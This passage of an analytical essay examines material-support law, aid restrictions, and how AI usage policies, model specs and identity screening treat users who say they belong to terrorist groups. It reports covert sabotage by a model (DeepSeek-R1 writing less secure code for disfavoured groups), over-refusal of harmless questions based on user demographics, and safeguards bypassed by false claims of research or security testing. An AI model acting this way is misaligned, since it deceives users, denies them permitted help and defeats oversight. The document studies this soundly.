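Germany's separate offence of supporting a terrorist organisation is much closer to § 2339B. Any advantage to the organisation is enough, even if it can't be measured. In October 2024 the BGH had to decide whether the offence covered a mother and sister who had sent money to a woman in ISIS.

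The woman had moved to Syria in 2014 with her husband and three children. By 2018 two husbands had died there and ISIS had stopped paying her, so she asked her family for help. Her mother sent money 44 times over almost four years, in sums of €150 to €400, and her sister contributed to nine of the payments. The woman received about €170 a month for herself and four children. Both relatives despised ISIS. They gave investigators their messages, kept urging her to leave and checked what she had spent the money on before they sent more.

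Prosecutors relied on fungibility, arguing that the family's money saved ISIS what it would otherwise have spent on the woman. The BGH (2024) rejected this on the evidence, because ISIS could no longer support its fighters' widows and had stopped paying them whether or not they had money from abroad. In the earlier fungibility formula, the chance that the group would have paid was roughly zero.

The court also considered whether the payments gave ISIS legitimacy. When sympathisers raise money for ISIS women in general, other members see that the movement supports its members, which can strengthen their loyalty. A mother's private transfers to her daughter do not have this effect. The US Supreme Court accepted both arguments as generally true of terrorist groups, while the German court asked whether either was true of these payments.

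The court did accept that the money made it easier for the woman to live as an ISIS member and raise her children in its ideology. It still refused to allow a trial. It held that such help is not a crime, at least where the member is not carrying out a task for the group or committing further crimes for it, if:

- the helper acts for personal reasons, such as a close family tie
- the help is for living costs and has no specific connection to the group's aims
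- its amount and frequency match basic needs
- the helper has solid grounds to trust that the member will use it as promised
- it does not strengthen the member's resolve

The court applied the same conditions to a second charge of breaking EU sanctions and stressed that the exception is narrow. A wealthy uncle who sent €5,000 and asked no questions would probably not qualify. Lane and Letts might have qualified if they had lived in Munich, though a German court would first have asked what they knew about their son's activities and how he would spend the money.

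The ruling concerned relatives, but the judges cited legal scholars who would also exempt people who sell food, clothes or vehicles to members, or rent them flats, as long as the deal has no specific connection to the group's aims. On that view, a German mechanic may repair a member's own motorcycle but may not maintain the group's trucks, because that benefits the organisation directly. *Dhirane* suggests a similar line between a member's private needs and the group's, but American judges have not stated it explicitly.

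### Do the bans stop lawful aid?

Aid groups complain that broad bans also scare people away from legal work. The Charity & Security Network, which campaigns for charities on this issue, says the Humanitarian Law Project postponed its training for the PKK because it feared prosecution. But the Supreme Court later held that Congress could forbid that training, so the postponement isn't evidence that the ban deters lawful work.

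*Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, a survey the same network published in 2017, is more useful. It covered a random sample of 305 American charities that work abroad. About two-thirds had had trouble with banks, 37% reported delayed transfers, and 42% had sometimes carried cash instead. Cash is harder to trace than a bank transfer, so the banks' caution may make it easier for terrorists to get hold of aid money. But the charities were describing their own experience, and banks also worry about money laundering and ordinary sanctions, so the survey cannot show how much of the trouble comes from the material support law.

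The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a smaller effect in 2018. It examined 18 American-funded aid projects in risky places. The groups running seven of them had experienced banking problems, but only one said these had harmed its project. The sample may not be representative, because the auditors chose the projects themselves and government-funded groups probably find banks more helpful than small private charities do.

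American humanitarian funding in Somalia fell by 88% between 2008 and 2010, after the United States designated al-Shabaab, and famine followed in 2011. The designation was only one cause of the drop in funding, since al-Shabaab was also attacking aid workers and expelling agencies. Still, Washington relaxed its rules for aid groups once the famine began, which suggests that officials thought the rules were hindering aid.

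Governments reply that they do not prosecute genuine aid workers. British guidance describes the risk of prosecution for legitimate humanitarian work as low. In a 2023 strategy on banks that drop whole classes of customer, the US Treasury acknowledged that this hurts charities but named profitability as the banks' main reason. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Department of Justice called the ban on material support a vital part of the fight against terrorism. The plaintiffs answered that the department had not named any prosecution that a narrow exception for them would have prevented.

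The Treasury is probably right about profit, but the law may still be partly to blame. A charity's account earns a bank little, so even a small risk of prosecution or a fine can make the account not worth keeping. Promises not to prosecute do little to help, because they do not bind later prosecutors or stop victims from suing. A written exemption should reassure banks more. Researchers could test this by comparing how often banks refused charities' transfers before and after Resolution 2664 was adopted in December 2022, both in places where it removed the main legal obstacle and in places where national terrorism laws still applied.

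## How do AI companies' rules and models treat a user's identity?

Like a bank that turns a charity away, an AI company applies its own policies as well as the law. Each company has a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its products. Some also publish a longer document on how the model should behave. A model may therefore answer a Hezbollah member's question about his motorcycle, and the company may still close his account later.

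### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to use the company's products, including its Claude models, to give "material support" to any group or person "associated with violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". The phrase "material support" comes from the criminal statute, but the policy does not define it or say how close an association has to be.

Read literally, this covers far more than § 2339B. It applies even if no government has designated the group. Like the immigration bar, it covers help to an individual, even one who isn't a member. Because it includes "hateful behavior," it also covers groups that have never used violence. If "material support" has its statutory meaning, which includes any service, the rule forbids a bookkeeper from using Claude to prepare invoices for a lawful but racist club.

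Anthropic probably doesn't mean to go that far. It may be using "material" in the everyday sense of substantial, which is close to how Justice Breyer wanted to read the statute. But customers have to guess which meaning applies, and Anthropic can warn them, limit their access or close their accounts if it merely suspects a violation.

The policy governs what people do with Claude, and its ban on material support does not expressly exclude anyone for belonging to a group. An odd result is that a shopkeeper who asks Claude to translate a letter for his neighbour, a Hezbollah member, seems to be supporting an "individual" associated with terrorism, but if the neighbour pastes in the same letter himself, it is hard to say that he is supporting anyone but himself. The neighbour would clearly break the rule if he used Claude to plan maintenance for Hezbollah's trucks, because that would support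 the organisation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, start by assuming "the very best of our users", but people who break the rules can lose access. The previous version, from October 2025, prohibited using OpenAI's services for terrorism or violence but did not mention material support. The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also barred content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism, with possible exceptions for purposes such as education.

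A Hezbollah member's question about his own spark plug would not break either of those rules in any ordinary sense. Whether truck maintenance "facilitates" terrorism depends on how far one accepts the fungibility argument, which holds that any money Hezbollah saves can pay for violence. If one accepts it fully, even an oil change facilitates terrorism, but few people would use the word that way.

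OpenAI has dealt with forbidden customers in a separate contract, its terms of use. In 2025 these terms barred anyone from using its services for the benefit of a person with whom trade law restricts dealings. This passes the sanctions rules on to users, so it excludes a Hezbollah financier blocked under sanctions but not an unlisted member asking for himself.

### When the user reveals a harmful aim

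OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to refuse a user who indicates "illicit intent", even if the models would give someone else the same information. Its example uses school-level geometry. One user says he is building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume so that he can buy enough explosives. The model should refuse. Another user asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size, and the model should answer that it is 4/3 × π cubic metres, or about 4.2.

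OpenAI's reason is that helping the first man would be "an implicit endorsement" of what he is doing. OpenAI seems to be saying that a model should not take part in a bombing at all, even by doing a calculation. This differs from the usual argument that help causes harm, because anyone can look up the formula and withholding it hardly slows him down. It also differs from the Supreme Court's argument about legitimacy, since nobody else sees a private chat.

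A more practical argument for the same rule is that a model cannot tell which small step a bomber is stuck on. If he has announced what he is building, the answer to any of his questions may be what gets him past that step, and refusing them all loses nothing of value.

When the user's intention is unclear, OpenAI tells the model to assume the best and help, unless another rule forbids it. OpenAI also says the model should never ask about a user's intention to decide whether to refuse. In the example of the bomb's volume, OpenAI counts asking "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" as a mistake.

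A rule against questioning people's motives fits awkwardly with sanctions practice. If a customer mentions Hezbollah, a careful firm would ask whom the service is for. The rule may allow that question, since strictly it is about who benefits and not about motive, but a model trained never to question people's motives may well not ask it.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the previous one line by line. He found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the editions "philosophically and practically similar" overall, so the rule on illicit intent has probably survived in some form.

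The new edition gives more guidance on context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as using a person's history without overgeneralising from it. Some chatbots retain earlier conversations, so if a man mentions in March that he belongs to Hezbollah and asks about his boiler in June, the model may still have access to the earlier remark. Refusing to discuss the boiler because of that remark would seem to be the overgeneralising that OpenAI warns against.

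Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Claude should think and behave, and relies more on judgement than on rules. It treats a stated harmful aim much as OpenAI does. Claude should explain how to reset the password for an online bank account, but not to someone who says the account is his grandmother's and that he wants to steal her money.

Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little harm.

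Suppose a thousand people write that they belong to Hezbollah and that their motorcycles won't start. Some are joking, testing the model or writing a novel, and some really are members with a broken motorcycle. Even if all of them are members, the answer is ordinary repair advice, most of which is in the owner's manual, so this way of thinking favours helping. It favours refusing if the message adds that the motorcycle will carry a bomb to a market, because the stakes are much higher and hardly anyone with an honest reason would write that.

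### Membership is not an aim

A user who writes "I belong to Hezbollah" reveals something about his loyalties, but not what he will do with the answer. Some members may have joined to kill people, but others may run the payroll or have joined because everyone in their village did. Even a member who has killed for the group may ask for help with his motorcycle only because he needs it for errands.

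In one example in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user says he has been considering joining the Islamic State. OpenAI wants the model to discourage him without lecturing. The model should tell him that the group is a designated organisation with a record of killing and that supporting it is illegal in many places, and suggest that he talk to someone he trusts. He does not ask for practical help, so the example does not settle what the model should do if he also asks an ordinary question, such as why his boiler is making a noise.

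Context can make a harmless request suspect even when the user states no aim. In another example, a user writes that he has lost his job, can't pay the rent and wants to know where to buy a rope. OpenAI counts a list of shops as the wrong answer, because he may be thinking of suicide. Whether this example supports similar wariness towards a member of a terrorist group depends on what the member asks for. The analogy is weak for the motorcycle, because membership doesn't suggest a particular misuse of a spark plug in the way that the man's despair suggests a particular use of the rope. It would be stronger if the member asked for a large amount of fertiliser.

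OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to handle questions that could have a good or a bad purpose. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which it published in August 2025, describes training that judges whether the *answer* is safe. For example, someone who asks how much energy it takes to light a firework may be planning a party or building a bomb. By this standard, the user's membership matters much less, since advice about a spark plug is about as safe to give to a member as to anyone else.

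Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model should translate text that the user supplies even if it would not normally write text of that kind, because the user already has the content and many other tools could translate it. This resembles the point that help has no value to a group that can get it free. The exception does not override the Model Spec's other rules, such as the one against content that "aids extremist agendas that promote violence", so it may not cover a recruitment leaflet. The letter about the boiler doesn't need an exception. OFAC, by contrast, has treated even light editing as a service that needs permission.

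The table applies both companies' documents to a request for help with an engine. These readings are inferences from the general rules, and neither company has endorsed them.

| What the user has revealed | OpenAI (2025 edition) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| He belongs to Hezbollah | Probably help | Probably help |
| The engine is in one of Hezbollah's trucks | Unclear, because the repair might "aid" an extremist agenda | Depends on how likely the trucks are to be used for violence |
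| He will use the vehicle to carry a bomb | Refuse | Refuse |
| He wants to shoot someone, but the engine seems to have nothing to do with it | Respond to the threat; unclear whether to help with the engine | Be much more cautious, and probably refuse if the vehicle could play a part |

The truck is the hardest case for a model, as it was for the mechanic. A model that considers only whether its answer could lead to violence might help with the truck, and the company could then have provided a service to a designated organisation. OpenAI tells its models not to break the law, but a model would need to know a good deal about American terrorism law to recognise that helping with an oil change might break it.

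### Whether the models follow the rules

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) checked models from several companies against their makers' published rules and found significant gaps. Learning how a model treats a member of a terrorist group therefore requires testing it.

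The security company CrowdStrike came close to doing so with DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike asked it to write computer code and changed only who the code was for. The Washington Post reported the first results that September. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, about 23% of the answers to standard requests were insecure or faulty. The figure rose to more than 42% when the code was for an Islamic State project. DeepSeek also refused 61% of the Islamic State requests and 45% of those for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

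Refusals and flaws together reduce the number of working programs a user gets. Suppose the Islamic State makes 100 such requests and the higher rate of flaws applies to the code that DeepSeek agrees to write. DeepSeek refuses 61 requests and writes 39 programs, of which about 16 are faulty. The group gets about 23 sound programs, while a customer who gave no identity and met no refusals would get 77.

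CrowdStrike published a fuller account in November, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks, such as querying a database, and added a phrase to the system prompt, the background instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. The phrase might say that the code was for a financial institution, or for one based in Tibet. The researchers wrote 121 versions of the instructions, including some with "run by the Islamic State". They sent each task with each version five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

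DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any added phrase, and 27.2% of the time, or about 43% more often, when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reported significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, but it gave no separate figure for the Islamic State. The September figures for that group therefore come from a newspaper's account of CrowdStrike's results.

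Another AI model graded the code. When a human checked 85 of the answers, the grader was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time. If it made mistakes equally often on the Tibet and baseline code, they should not have created the difference between the two, because random errors tend to hide a difference. But they could have created it if mentions of Tibet in the code led the grader to mark it more harshly. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it removed such clues. Some failures, though, were too obvious to be grading errors. When asked to build a website for a Uyghur community, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly produced one with severe security holes, and in one version anyone could open the administrator's page.

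### Why an identity might make code worse

CrowdStrike suggests that the bad code is a side effect of DeepSeek training the model to follow official Chinese values, as Chinese law requires. The model may have come to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and so behaved badly in general when a prompt contained them. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow matter makes a model behave badly on others. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for groups that the Chinese government dislikes.

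The Decoder mentions a third explanation, that models may have seen less good code from places like Tibet. This seems weaker, because the requests were in English and a payment page for a Tibetan bank needs the same code as one for a Swiss bank. CrowdStrike also asked for a football fan club's website, which is just as likely to be the work of amateurs as a small campaigning group's, and found much less serious flaws. That is evidence against the idea that the model was imitating the websites such groups tend to have.

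None of these explanations was designed for the Islamic State, which nearly every government condemns. CrowdStrike's favoured explanation may still apply, since any model learns from its training data to associate the group with atrocities. If so, models from American companies could have the same problem without any political censorship. CrowdStrike warns that other models may react to their own trigger words.

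The refusals look more deliberate. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so CrowdStrike could read it. In some of the Falun Gong cases, the reasoning described the group as sensitive, turned to the technical question, and laid out a detailed plan, but the model then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals came from the model's training and not from an outside filter.

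Quietly writing worse code is harder to defend than refusing, because the customer doesn't know to look elsewhere and may install the faulty code. If the code runs the pumps at a waterworks in a town the Islamic State controls, residents will suffer too. The company would probably gain no legal protection either, because providing a poor service can still violate § 2339B.

DeepSeek-R1 is nearly two years old, so these results are a poor guide to how current models behave. They also concern an organisation's projects, so they are more relevant to a request about the group's trucks than to one about a member's own motorcycle.

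### Other identities that change the answer

Experiments on more ordinary identities have found similar effects. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 short biographies of imaginary users. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the user was young, female or Asian-American. The American football team a user supported also affected how likely the model was to refuse.

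Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) report in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of harmless questions about science and common misconceptions when a biography accompanying the question described a foreign user with little education and poor English. It refused fewer than 4% without a biography. It also declined to answer some questions about subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered them for other users.

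These models are old too, and nobody had told them that the user was a terrorist. That second fact makes the results more worrying for people who only resemble terrorists. If a model becomes more cautious when a user mentions Hezbollah, it may also be more cautious with a student who mentions that Hezbollah runs the clinic on her street. A company that trained its model to refuse members of terrorist groups would need to check how often it also refused people who live near them.

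### What a claim to be a researcher does

Users can also describe themselves in ways that make a model more willing to help. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 requests based on how terrorists actually use AI. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that models complied with 17% of the requests in their plain form. When the testers presented the same requests as research, without changing the technical content, compliance rose to 42%.

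So the models gave a lot of weight to a stated purpose they could not check. This is hard to avoid entirely, because real researchers do ask about bombs, and a model that ignored what people say about themselves would refuse many of them. The increase is still alarming, because an attacker can just as easily claim to be doing research.

Across the whole benchmark, about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused fully in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. They refused around 80% of the requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting hold of guns. Two models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

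Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative minimum because it used single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 ways of misusing AI that it has identified. It campaigns for more testing of this kind, so it has some interest in alarming results, but it describes its method openly enough for others to challenge.

The benchmark did not test harmless requests, so its scores don't show whether a model would help a member of Hezbollah with one. A model that refuses to discuss bombs with anyone could get a perfect score, whether or not it would answer a member's question about a boiler. A model with a poor score might explain a weapon to someone who claims to be a researcher and still refuse to translate a member's letter to his landlord.

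CrowdStrike's Islamic State requests come closer, but in a direct test the user would say he is a member. Researchers could ask leading models for help with the motorcycle, the flour and the letter, changing only one sentence about the user. In one version he would say nothing about himself. In others he would be a member of Hezbollah, a former member, a member's sister, a journalist, or a man who plans an attack. Researchers would need to grade the quality of the help as well as count refusals, because DeepSeek-R1 often neither did what the user asked nor openly refused. Comparing the member's results with those of the man planning an attack would show whether a model distinguishes membership from intent to attack, and comparing them with the sister's would show how much it also restricts help to a member's relatives.

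## Would screening AI users by identity work?

When a user tells a chatbot that he belongs to Hezbollah, the model has only his word for it. A company could instead find out who its users are and adopt an identity-aware policy, under which it decides what to provide based on the person as well as the request. Checking identity works fairly well for deciding who may use a few dangerous functions, but badly for finding terrorists among everyone who wants help with a letter or an engine.

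### Three ways to use an identity

To refuse someone an account based on his identity, a company needs his real name and a list to check it against. It decides before he has asked for anything, and in practice it mostly defers to the officials who wrote the list. A Hezbollah financier on OFAC's list would lose all help, including help with his spark plug. Sanctions law already forbids companies to serve him.

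A company can also limit what an account can do. It might let everyone ask about engines but only security professionals ask how to break into a computer network. It then has to find out whether a user has a good reason for asking, which is easier than finding out whether the user is a terrorist.

A company can instead tell the model who the user is, for example by adding a note to the model's instructions that the user may belong to a designated organisation. This lets the company convey uncertainty about the user's identity, and the model can still treat a question about a spark plug differently from one about a detonator. But this approach relies on the model's judgement, and CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek showed that a few words about a customer can make a model's work worse without anyone noticing. Once a company confirms that a user is a blocked person, it also can't let the model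 decide whether to help, because the law already determines that.

| Design | What the company needs to know | Who decides | What happens to an unlisted Hezbollah member with a broken motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the account | His name, and who is on the list | Officials and the company | He gets help, because his name is not on the list |
| Limit functions | Whether he qualifies for a risky function | The company | He gets help with the motorcycle but not with hacking |
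| Tell the model | Anything that suggests membership | The model, request by request | It depends on the model |

### What companies already check

Anthropic asks some users to prove their identity before they can use certain capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, they must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. These checks establish who users are but not which groups they belong to, so a Hezbollah member whose name isn't on any list could pass with his own passport.

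These checks are more useful for limiting functions. Anthropic's strongest models can find and exploit flaws in software, which helps the people who defend networks as well as those who attack them. Anthropic therefore blocks many such requests by default, and relaxes the blocks for people who qualify. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access:

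- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation carry out authorised attacks to test its security. A testing firm must supply evidence such as a professional accreditation.
- Specialized Access lets up to 25 people test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

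Even approved users may not make a request with a stated malicious intent.

Anthropic runs a similar Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic says Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because people could also use the answers to do harm. Two people who ask the same question about a virus may get different answers because only one of them has credentials.

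OpenAI gave its reasons for a comparable scheme in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026). It argued that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user. It promised "clear, objective criteria", including strong identity checks, to avoid choosing arbitrarily who may defend their own systems.

The scheme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which also reduces them on OpenAI's newest models. The criteria are less objective than OpenAI promised, because it also makes a subjective judgement about how far an applicant could strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". If someone fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff are not allowed to explain the checks behind the result or override it. This secrecy makes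 the checks harder to cheat, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. After fixing an error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individuals and told them to apply again.

### Ownership and nationality

Anthropic also turns customers away because of where they are or who owns them. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred companies more than half owned by firms based in places it does not serve, such as China. Some Chinese companies had avoided earlier limits by using subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic argued that China's government can force companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that these companies might use Claude's answers to train rival models. The rule resembles OFAC's 50 per cent rule, but it applies to owners even if nobody has accused them of wrongdoing.

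In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that, to comply, it had to switch both models off for everyone.

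Anthropic did not explain why it couldn't exclude only foreigners. It probably didn't know which users were foreign, since an address in Ohio doesn't reveal anyone's nationality. The government has since lifted the controls, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. To apply such controls reliably, developers would have to ask nearly every user for a passport, and they would then treat harmless foreigners, such as a nurse in Leeds, the same way as a Russian spy.

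### Know-your-customer rules and shared warnings

Banks have to verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who study AI policy, proposed similar rules for companies that rent out the huge amounts of computing power needed to train an advanced model. They worried that a foreign company could rent chips that export controls stopped it from buying, and that governments would not know who was building dangerous models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Egan and Heim's plan has the advantage that few customers rent computing power on that scale, but it would not affect people who only use a finished model, such as a man who asks one about his boiler.

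Other proposals would have AI companies share information, since a terrorist banned by Anthropic can try OpenAI. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) proposes that companies and governments send reports of terrorist misuse to a central team, which would check them and circulate warnings. Its author, Nathan Heath, runs an AI safety start-up and tests models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The team could be part of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body whose members already share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Heath argues that these fingerprints identify content but don't show how someone misused a model, so he wants methods of getting round safeguards and typical patterns of misuse shared as well.

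GIFCT already has some of the means to do this. GIFCT (2025) describes sessions in which safety staff from member companies compared threats and discussed how to share information. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* reports that Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a separate AI threat fusion centre because intelligence agencies, companies and researchers each hold part of the information. War on the Rocks reports that two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also want AI developers to receive more information. The latter recommends sharing national security intelligence.

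Heath's plan sensibly focuses on methods rather than names. A warning about a new way to extract bomb recipes helps every company and harms no innocent user. A shared list of suspects would affect people on every service that used it, including anyone listed by mistake.

### One billion users

In a hypothetical example, an AI service has one billion users, and 10,000 of them are on a sanctions list. Software that compares every user's name with the list catches 90% of the listed users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

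The software flags 9,000 listed users (10,000 × 0.9) and 999,990 other people (999,990,000 × 0.001), so about 0.9% of the flags are right. If the company closed every flagged account, it would cut off 111 innocent people for every listed user, and 1,000 listed users would keep their accounts. If employees spent ten minutes on each flag instead, they would need about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 90 people.

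More information greatly reduces false matches. Suppose the service also compares years of birth. This rules out 98% of the false matches, but it also loses a tenth of the true ones, because some listed people lie and some entries on the list are wrong. The service then asks everyone still flagged for a passport. That clears 99% of the remaining innocent users, but a fifth of the remaining listed users get through with forged or borrowed papers.

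| Check | Listed users flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 9,000 | 999,990 | 0.9% |
| Name and year of birth | 8,100 | 20,000 | 29% |
| Name, year of birth and passport | 6,480 | 200 | 97% |

At the end, nearly every flag is correct, but the service misses 3,520 listed users instead of 1,000 and has asked about 20,000 innocent people for their passports. These results depend on the invented percentages, but any check will produce mostly false matches if it wrongly flags far more people than the list contains.

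The same arithmetic counts against leaving the decision to the model. If the company passed every name-only match to the model, more than 99% of its notes would be about the wrong person. If those notes made the model even slightly warier, about a million people would get worse service for no reason.

Verification programmes avoid most of this problem because companies use them to find people to trust. If 50,000 security workers applied to one and the company wrongly refused 1% of them, 500 people would miss out on some extra functions but keep the ordinary service.

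### The man on "a terrorist list"

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealer with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". The credit agency TransUnion had put an alert on his report that his name matched one in OFAC's database, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, which TransUnion (2020) attached to its Supreme Court petition. His middle initial and date of birth did not match those of the listed people, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out. The dealer sold the car to Ramirez's wife instead, and Ramirez was worried enough to cancel a holiday in Mexico.

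TransUnion had compared only first and last names. In *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC*, the Ninth Circuit noted that the company could have run more accurate searches, and that another appeals court had warned it in 2010 that its practice broke the law on credit reports. TransUnion had created the alerts because businesses feared OFAC's fines, and a business that fears a fine has little reason to question an alert.

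Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that supported him in court, says in its case summary, *Transunion v. Ramirez*, that all of them were falsely labelled terrorists. A jury awarded them $60 million. But in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court threw out most of the claims by five votes to four. It held that 1,853 people had suffered a concrete harm, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 also had false alerts in their files, but they could not recover damages in federal court because they had not shown that any business saw the alerts. The parties later settled, and a judge gave final approval in December 2022, according to LexBlog.

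The ruling offers little help to someone an AI company wrongly flags. Ramirez relied on a law about credit reports, which probably doesn't cover a decision to close a chatbot account. Even under a similar law for AI companies, a false flag that stayed in one company's files wouldn't give the user grounds to sue. If companies shared their flags, the user could lose several services at once. The user would then have a stronger claim, but only after the harm had occurred.

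### Whom do the lists name?

Screening can find only the people on the list, and OFAC does not list every member of a group by name. Hezbollah's leader claimed in 2021 to have 100,000 fighters. Even if OFAC had listed a hypothetical 1,000 of them, perfect screening would find only 1%.

Screening users by identity would miss some dangerous people because they belong to no terrorist organization. Akayed Ullah bombed the New York subway for ISIS but had no contact with the group, so even a complete list of its members would not have included him. Screening could also flag people who are not generally considered violent, since OFAC's list has included judges of the International Criminal Court.

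The lists also change for reasons that have little to do with any one user. A cartel's bookkeeper, for example, doesn't become more dangerous when the government designates the cartel. In February 2025 the State Department designated six Mexican cartels and two other gangs, Tren de Aragua and MS-13, and that November it added four far-left groups in Europe, including Antifa Ost in Germany.

Governments also remove people and groups from their lists. Until December 2024 the United States offered $10 million for information about Ahmed al-Sharaa, the leader of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham. He became Syria's president the following month. In November 2025, after his group lost its FTO designation, the Treasury took him off the sanctions list and President Trump received him at the White House. Removing a group that has changed its behaviour is a good use of a list, but a company that relied on the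 list to judge character would have had to reverse its judgment of him within a year.

Governments also disagree about which groups to list. The United States lists all of Hezbollah, but the European Union listed only its military wing in 2013. Russia put Meta, which owns Facebook, on its list of terrorists and extremists in 2022, and added what it calls the international LGBT movement in 2024. An AI company that followed every government's list would have to refuse to serve gay Russians, while one that followed only the American lists would be applying American foreign policy to its users everywhere.

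Supporters of screening can reply that an official list is at least public, and that people on it have some way to challenge their listing. A company's secret list of suspected members would offer neither protection. This is a good argument for using official lists where the law requires it, but not for using them to judge who is dangerous.

### Forged papers and borrowed accounts

A listed user can also give a false name. Shaheen and colleagues, in the survey of sanctions risks discussed earlier, describe how North Korean agents used stolen identities, invented online personas and AI tools to get remote computing jobs at American companies. Some connected through computers in the United States to appear to be working there. People who can fool an employer for months could probably also pass an automated check that takes a few minutes. Others will borrow an account or ask a relative to type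 the question. Anthropic forbids users to resell access without permission or to get around a ban through someone else's account, but it can enforce these rules only when it detects a violation.

The case for identity checks is strongest where the alternative is to take users at their word. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes how a small group of hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. They got past the models' safeguards by posing as security testers, which an accreditation check would have made harder. OpenAI requires individuals in its trusted access scheme to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). This makes an account harder to steal, but its owner can still let someone else use it.

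Screening can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone. A forged passport takes money and time to get, and using one gives prosecutors evidence that the user knew he was breaking the rules. These benefits matter more for hacking tools than for repair advice, since a company gains little by making it harder to ask about a spark plug.

### Privacy and people without papers

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and an identity check can link those conversations to a passport. TechRadar found that Anthropic's plans had worried some users. Anthropic replies that an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems or train models on them. These protections are useful, but an outside company can lose data too. In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked one of its contractors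 might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The danger is greater for a dissident in Tehran, who may be safe only as long as nobody can connect her name to her questions.

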